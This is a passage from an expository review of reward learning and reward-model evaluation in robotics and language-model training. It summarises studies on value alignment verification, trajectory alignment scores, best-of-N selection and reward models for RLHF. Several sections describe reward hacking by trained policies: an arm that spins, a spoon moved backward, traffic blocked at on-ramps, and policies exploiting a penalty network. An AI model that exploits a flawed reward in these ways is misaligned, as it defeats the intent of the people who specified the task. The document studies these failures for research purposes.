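| Slider, information gain | .62 | .92 | .90 | 1.00 |
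| Slider, maximum regret | .57 | .96 | .75 | 1.00 |
| Slider, random | .52 | .89 | .77 | .99 |
| Choice, information gain | .52 | .89 | .79 | .98 |
| Choice, maximum regret | .47 | .91 | .67 | .96 |
| Choice, random | .40 | .85 | .63 | .93 |

With the slider, maximum regret reached essentially the best possible reward with an alignment of .75, slightly lower than the alignment random questions achieved. Information gain raised alignment to .90, but there was essentially no more reward to gain. With ordinary choices, maximum regret led on reward after five questions but fell behind information gain by the twentieth, so the advantage of aiming at behaviour was temporary.

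When noise was low, maximum regret was worse than random questioning at predicting users' answers to random comparisons. Relative reward doesn't measure this kind of accuracy. Wilde and colleagues explain that maximum regret concentrates on nearly optimal trajectories and learns little about how to rank mediocre ones.

Two studies with people give more direct evidence. Participants taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink by answering ten questions per method, then rated the trajectory planned with the learned weights from 1 to 5. In the first study, with 18 people and random questions, the slider gave a log-likelihood of −36.2 on held-out answers, better than the −51.2 for choices, but its average rating was 3.6, against 3.9 for choices. In the second, with 14 people and information-gain questions, the slider had a log-likelihood of −28.8 and an average rating of 4.5, against −46.0 and 4.2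 for choices. Neither difference in ratings was statistically significant, so people liked the resulting behaviour about equally even though the slider predicted their answers much better. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in this task, and that a harder task might reveal a difference between the methods.

### A driving test for learned weights

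Sometimes the robot has already learned its weights, perhaps from someone else, and the user only needs to check whether they are good enough. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this check to a driving test. It defines a robot as ε-value aligned if, from every starting state, the robot's policy earns within ε of the best achievable value under the user's reward, so an ε of zero requires optimal behaviour.

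The exact test compares, in every state, each action that is best for the user with each action that isn't. Let ψ be the difference in expected features between taking the first action and taking the second, if the user's best policy is followed afterwards. The robot passes if its weights w' satisfy w' · ψ > 0 for every such difference. Many of these conditions follow from others, and a linear program can remove the redundant ones. The tester plans only once, under the user's own reward, and can then test any number of robots.

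The two-route kitchen has a single condition, −3w₁ + 4w₂ > 0. The estimate (.1, .9) satisfies it with an alignment of only .78 with the user's weights of (.5, .5), while (.6, .4) does not, despite an alignment of .98.

Passing the test guarantees optimal behaviour if the robot plans optimally for its own weights and uses the same features as the user. Failing is less conclusive, because when two actions are equally good for the user, the robot must rate both above every worse one. A robot that reliably takes one but undervalues the other can fail without doing harm.

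If the robot can't report its weights, the tester can ask which of two trajectories it prefers. In a small grid world where the user values a green goal at 50, white squares at −1 and blue water at −50, two such questions were enough. One tested whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing extra white squares, and the other whether it preferred crossing white squares to crossing water. Watching the robot act can't provide the same certainty, because a robot that moves at random might take a good action every time someone looks.

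Most users can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from users' answers to comparisons. They kept the comparisons in which the estimated difference in reward was at least ε and removed redundant ones. In a driving simulation with simulated users, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these used six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate.

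### Scoring weights against an expert's preferences

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use preferences in a similar way but give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. An expert compares pairs of trajectories, and the coefficient measures how often the rewards agree:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts those that tie only for the expert. If there are 15 pairs, no ties and 12 agreements, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Unlike the formula for alignment, this one doesn't contain w_user, so researchers can use it with real people.

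The first part of the study tested whether the coefficient helps people who set weights by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a craft on a pad. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final weights.

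Agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it (p = .042). The group with the score also reported a lower workload. But the samples are tiny. The group without the score had five participants, and its standard error of .20 implies that one participant's weights succeeded in essentially every trial and the other four participants' weights in essentially none. Tuning was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

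The second part therefore automates the tuning. Counting agreements gives no gradient to follow, so a loss called Soft-TAC replaces each count with a smooth function, tanh(a · difference in reward), where a sets how sharply it switches between −1 and 1. The function flattens out when the model is badly wrong about a pair, so that pair has little effect on training. The usual cross-entropy loss, which comes from the Boltzmann model, still gives such pairs a large gradient, even if the expert made a mistake.

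Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large a, the reward functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that agree with every preference, provided at least one such function exists. They also prove that label noise doesn't change the best solution if each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabelled. Neither theorem requires the weights to be close to anyone's true weights.

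In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned weights had a success rate of .70 with Soft-TAC and .50 with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained with the task's built-in reward had a success rate of 1.00. The difference between the two methods was clearer in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the learner set one weight, on progress along the track, from 1,429 preferences for faster laps. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight had an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward.

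### What accurate weights offer that good behaviour does not

The best questions for one kitchen can be the wrong ones for another. Suppose the robot with four candidate shares asked about the two routes and learned that the user's share is .1, .2 or .3. In a second kitchen, the safe route adds 2.5 metres for each point of risk it removes. Users at .1 and .2 want that route but a user at .3 doesn't, so the robot can't tell which route to take. The question about 3 extra metres, which looked wasteful in the first kitchen, would have told it. A robot that will work in many kitchens therefore has good reason to learn the weights themselves.

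Brown and colleagues prove that if the robot's reward differs from the user's by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the robot is ε-value aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions and dynamics differ. With γ = .9 and ε = 1, the permitted error is .05 per state. The guarantee is consistent with the theorem of unbounded loss because its condition limits the error in the reward, not just in the weights.

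A tester who can build any environment needs only two to check the condition, however many states there are. The tester first scales the user's and the robot's rewards to run from 0 to 1. In every state except the user's best and worst, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. For a state that the user values at .6, the tester sets that probability to .55 in one environment and .65 in the other. A robot that stays in the first and gambles in the second must value the state between .55 and .65. The tester needs to see the robot's whole policy in both environments, which is rarely possible outside theory.

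People can also inspect the learned weights, which helped explain the results in Gran Turismo. The default weight on progress was 1.0, while Soft-TAC learned 7.0 and cross-entropy learned 0.5. Muslimani and colleagues traced the low cross-entropy weight to preferences that the model couldn't fit, which cancelled out the effect of those it could.

In a second racing task, they trained agents on preferences for aggressive driving. Soft-TAC raised the weight on overtaking from .5 to 2.7 and cut the penalty for collisions from .5 to nearly zero. The resulting cars collided and left the track more often than cars with the default reward, but finished no better. An engineer could have seen from those two weights, before the race, that the reward barely penalised collisions.

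## Neural reward models, where accuracy on test comparisons stands in for accurate weights

A linear reward has one weight per feature, so researchers running a simulation can compare the estimated weights with the true ones. A neural reward model has nothing that corresponds to w'. It passes raw inputs, such as a robot's joint angles or the words of a reply, through layers of connected units to produce a score. Engineers also call its parameters weights, but no single parameter measures how much the user minds a long path. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing any score, so two networks can give identical scores even when the cosine between their parameters is low.

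Researchers compare scores instead of weights. Most often they measure accuracy on held-out comparisons, which requires only people's answers. If the true reward is known, as in simulation, they can also compute its correlation with the learned reward over a sample of situations. Both measures cover only the sampled situations, and a policy trained on the learned reward may steer toward very different ones.

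### High test accuracy and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers produced trajectories of varying quality by replacing some of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones, then labelled pairs of trajectories using each task's built-in true reward. A small network learned a reward from 52,326 labelled pairs, and a standard algorithm then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

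| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | .966 | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | .976 | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | .928 | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy a higher score than the successful one. The policy therefore failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because training failed to optimize it.

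In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, and a spinning arm moves much faster than anything in those data. In Feeding, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward backward movement of the spoon rather than closeness to the mouth. Suppose no spoon in the data goes past the mouth. Rewarding backward movement and rewarding closeness then rank every trajectory in the data identically, so test accuracy is perfect. But if a spoon ends up 15 centimetres behind the mouth, a reward equal to minus the distance gives −15, while one that counts backward movement from the mouth gives +15.

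The data were also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. Pairing up 324 trajectories gives exactly 52,326 comparisons, and the paper's other dataset sizes fit the same pattern, so the network probably saw only a few hundred trajectories.

Tien and colleagues found several factors that made the problem worse:

- Irrelevant inputs gave the network more accidental patterns to learn. In Reacher, performance fell almost in proportion to their number.
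- Noisy answers damaged the policy while test accuracy stayed high. One model with a validation accuracy of .995 produced worse behaviour than another with .985 that had learned from less data.
- Missing inputs could be disastrous. In one Feeding comparison, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same missing information.
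- Complicated features were hard to learn. In Itch Scratching, more data, larger networks, perfect answers and complete information did not produce a successful policy. Adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched improved performance dramatically.

In the last result, an expert had to supply the network with a feature. This weakens the common argument for neural rewards that nobody has to choose the features.

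Poor coverage also hurts linear learners, and one whose only feature was the spoon's backward movement would make the same mistake in Feeding. But when a linear reward has k known features, comparisons that constrain all k directions determine the reward everywhere, up to a constant. A neural network learns its own features, so many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons and differ outside them. More comparisons of the same kind don't determine which one it learns.

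Measuring the distance between reward functions doesn't avoid the problem. Tien and colleagues computed EPIC distances to the true reward for rewards learned from noisy and noise-free answers. The rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from noise-free answers over the situations used for reward learning, but farther from it over the situations the trained policies reached.

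### New policies trained on an old reward

Many systems alternate between learning the reward and training a policy on it, asking people to compare the policy's latest attempts. If the final policy behaves well, the reward looks good too. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

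In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original policy practised between rounds of questions but kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice improved the original policy and made the new ones worse. With 8 million steps of practice in total, most of the comparisons involved good running, whereas with 1 million they covered a wider range. The researchers suggest that comparisons of mostly good running give the reward model too little information about how to get from bad running to good. A new policy starts out running badly, whereas the original had already got past that stage.

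HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially linear in the robot's observations and actions, so a neural network can fail to recover even a reward that a few weights would describe. A linear learner would need the right inputs to do better.

McKinney and colleagues also used a small grid of two rooms in which the agent earns reward for staying in one. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and single networks sometimes gave it very high scores. As a result, some new policies earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed these failures in all 20 runs, because the networks' accidental high scores rarely coincided. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only them would have missed the difference. The effect of extra practice did not appear in this grid. They caution that neither remedy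 may work on larger problems.

*CriticHack* (2026) found a related failure in reward models that score robot behaviour from images. One of them, Robometer, recognised the requested action but not the requested object, so a robot can earn a high reward for acting on the wrong object. The paper concludes that neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the trained policy's success rate reveals whether the policy has learned to do this. It recommends testing reward models on examples where the robot performs the right action on the wrong object, and adding such examples to the training data. Its full training experiments cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per objective.

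### Choosing the best of N responses

A language model can use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, it writes N responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses how the reward model's errors affect the result. It considers two measures of error, both averaged over responses from the original language model, which it calls the reference model.

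Squared error is the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards. Pairwise error is the share of response pairs that the two rewards order differently, where a pair counts as half if only one reward ties it. A small value of one error doesn't guarantee a small value of the other. Scaling up one of the rewards can make the squared error very large without changing the pairwise error. Conversely, suppose a tenth of responses are excellent and the rest differ from each other in true reward by at most ε/2. If each learned reward is randomly too high or too low by ε, the squared error is only ε², but the pairwise error is at least 20% however small ε is.

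To state what follows for behaviour, Sriraman and Block compare the selected responses with those of another policy, π*. They measure how far π* is from the reference model π_ref by

E_M(π*‖π_ref) = average over responses y from π_ref of max(π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M, 0)

This is zero if π* never makes a response more than M times as likely as the reference model does. They prove that pairwise error and E_M alone do not bound the loss in expected reward, even if both are close to zero.

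In their construction, the top tenth of responses all receive the same score, but one in a hundred of these is actually worthless. The pairwise error is about .001 and, with M = 10, E_M is .01. A method that chooses uniformly among the top responses picks a worthless one 1% of the time. If the good ones are worth a million, it loses 10,000 on average, and the theorem does not limit their value. As with the proof of unbounded regret for linear weights, the absolute loss can be huge even when the proportional loss is small.

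A proportional loss can also be large. Suppose instead that 1% of responses are excellent and worth 1, another 1% look excellent but are worth .001, and the rest are worth 0. The reward model's only mistake is to rank the lookalikes above the excellent responses. It orders 99.98% of random pairs correctly, since the mistake affects only pairs that contain one of each.

| Responses to choose from | Average true reward | Win rate |
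|---|---|---|
| 10 | .09 | .58 |
| 69 | .25 | .86 |
| 300 | .05 | .98 |
| 1000 | .001 | .985 |

The win rate is the probability that the selected response is truly better than a random one from the reference model, with ties counting half. It keeps rising as more responses are sampled because the lookalikes beat 98% of responses. But average reward peaks at a sample of 69 responses and then falls almost to zero, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a lookalike. Selecting responses with a reward model that has near-perfect test accuracy can therefore lose almost all the available reward.

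Sriraman and Block's positive results concern win rate. They prove that, up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_K(π*‖π_ref), where K = N / log(1/ε)

and ε is the pairwise error. The first term grows with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. The second shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good one. With the best choice of N, no other method that works from samples and scores can improve on the worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

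They also propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the sampled responses instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The guarantee for this method doesn't get worse as N grows, but someone still has to choose M. In the lookalike example with a very large sample, choosing from the top 2% gives an average reward of .5, and choosing from the top 1% gives .001.

Sriraman and Block defend win rate by arguing that people usually supply only comparisons, so the numerical size of a reward may have little meaning. That is reasonable for rating chatbot replies but less reassuring for a robot, because win rate ignores how much worse one outcome is than another, and a mediocre outcome may include a broken plate.

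### A guarantee near a reference policy

The correlation between the learned and true rewards can give a guarantee if the trained policy stays close to the one that supplied the data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy and let r be the correlation between the two rewards over the states and actions that this policy encounters. They measure how far a new policy has moved by the chi-squared divergence

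χ² = average over the new policy's states and actions of (new frequency / reference frequency − 1)

A new policy that confines itself to half of what the reference policy does, twice as often, has a χ² of 1. One that confines itself to a tenth has a χ² of 9. If the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

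Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. If the correlation is .9 and the learned reward rises by 1, the true reward must rise by at least .43 when χ² is 2 and by at least .14 when χ² is 4. Once χ² exceeds about 5.3, the bound is negative and the new policy may be worse than the reference policy.

This bound resembles the one on alignment. Once their averages are subtracted, the two rewards can be treated as vectors, and r is the cosine of the angle between them, so √(1 − r²) again measures the part of the true reward that the learned one misses. The factor √χ² replaces the feature diameter and measures how far the new policy can exploit that part. The guarantee doesn't require weights or features, so it applies to neural networks. However, it compares the new policy with the reference policy rather than with the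 best available one, so a policy can satisfy it while losing most of the reward it could have earned.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a χ² penalty from the learned reward. They tested it in five environments with deliberately imperfect rewards. In traffic control, for example, the imperfect reward was average speed and the true one was total travel time. A policy trained on speed alone made cars block the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster.

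| Environment | Reference policy | Imperfect reward alone | With χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

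The figures are median true rewards over five runs. In every environment, training on the imperfect reward alone did worse than the reference policy, and training with the penalty added did better. In the pandemic simulation, though, the improvement was small compared with what the true reward made possible.

The table shows results for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and identifying it requires the true reward. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r, which an engineer also can't measure without the true reward. For the language model, the researchers used a larger reward model as the true reward, so that result doesn't show that people liked the responses more. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated reward.

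How one measures closeness matters. Language model training usually penalises differences in action probabilities, using a different measure, the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when tasks have several steps, almost none of the penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement, because small changes in actions can lead to very different states. In their glucose simulation, slightly lower insulin doses eventually take patients far outside the healthy range. Tien and colleagues had earlier tried a KL penalty for leaving the training data, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the network that estimated the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also estimate their penalty with a network, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out this failure in practice.

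### Scoring a reward without training a policy on it

Training a policy is the most direct test of a reward, but it takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids that computation by using Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well two rewards agree in ranking trajectories. The paper adds that TAC tests the whole ranking, not only the trajectories at the top. That is an advantage if the test set is broad enough, but Tien's networks also ranked their test trajectories well and still led to poor policies.

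Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, propose ranking policies instead. Their method assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert and the rejected ones from a single worse policy. It proceeds as follows:

1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate the long-run value of each action if the expert takes over afterwards.
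2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift this policy repeatedly towards actions with higher estimated value, keeping some of the intermediate policies. If the estimates are exact, each one is better than the last.
4. Run these policies, add up the rewards they earn under the reward model being tested, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the resulting order and the known one.

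The final score, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), averages this correlation over starting states. Wang and colleagues tested it on five rewards they designed to range from perfect to useless. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key and open a door.

| Reward | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | .98 | 1.00 | .99 |
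| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | .98 | 1.00 | .99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | .64 | 1.00 | .75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | .48 | 1.00 | .52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −.94 | −1.00 | −.93 |

TAC distinguished only the useless reward from the others, whereas the new score ranked all five in the intended order and treated the harmless shaping correctly. But these rewards are artificial, not learned, and the intended order comes from how the researchers built them.

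The method also tests a reward only on policies between the rejected behaviour and the expert's. If none of these policies spins the arm, a reward that favours spinning can still score highly. Wang and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary but not sufficient evidence of quality, because it applies only to situations the trajectories cover.

### Accuracy and the quality of trained language models

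In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Several recent studies have measured how well the reward model's accuracy predicts the trained language model's performance.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Accuracy on this test correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N selection, a similar task. Malik and colleagues describe accuracy as only a helpful signal for training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Performance after PPO could drop significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being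 trained. Choosing the most accurate reward model therefore doesn't reliably produce the best trained model.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Across three benchmarks, the correlations between the reward models' accuracy and the performance of the language models trained with them were .37, .38 and .22. A score that also counts the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of .95 on the first benchmark. This suggests that some correct verdicts rest on bad reasoning that harms training, although the paper is evaluating a score it proposed itself.

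For reward models that adapt to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its benchmark have Spearman correlations of .26 with best-of-N performance and .37 with performance after PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were between .03 and .14. But all the reported values are odd multiples of 1/35, as Spearman's formula gives when six models are ranked without ties. If only six models were compared, even a correlation of .37 could easily be due to chance.

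Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for why accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but an error's effect on training depends on how likely the language model is to produce the response. Errors on very unlikely responses make almost no difference, because the model rarely learns from them. Errors on responses that already score below average are usually harmless too, unless the response is actually the best one.

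Some errors even help. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes a response's log-odds-like score, or logit, at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − current average reward)

Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of .5, 1 and 0. The average reward is .31, so the mediocre answer's logit initially rises at a rate of .114 and the excellent answer's at .0069. Training therefore starts by pushing the model towards the mediocre answer more than 16 times as strongly. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average falls to .01 and only the excellent answer's logit rises. This less accurate reward model trains the model better. Shang and colleagues prove that, with the correct reward, a mediocre answer can delay progress for an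 arbitrarily long time.

They also designed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. In experiments with the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, these usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak. Their theory covers a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. Even in that setting, the same reward error can help one language model and harm another, depending on which answers each was likely to give before training.
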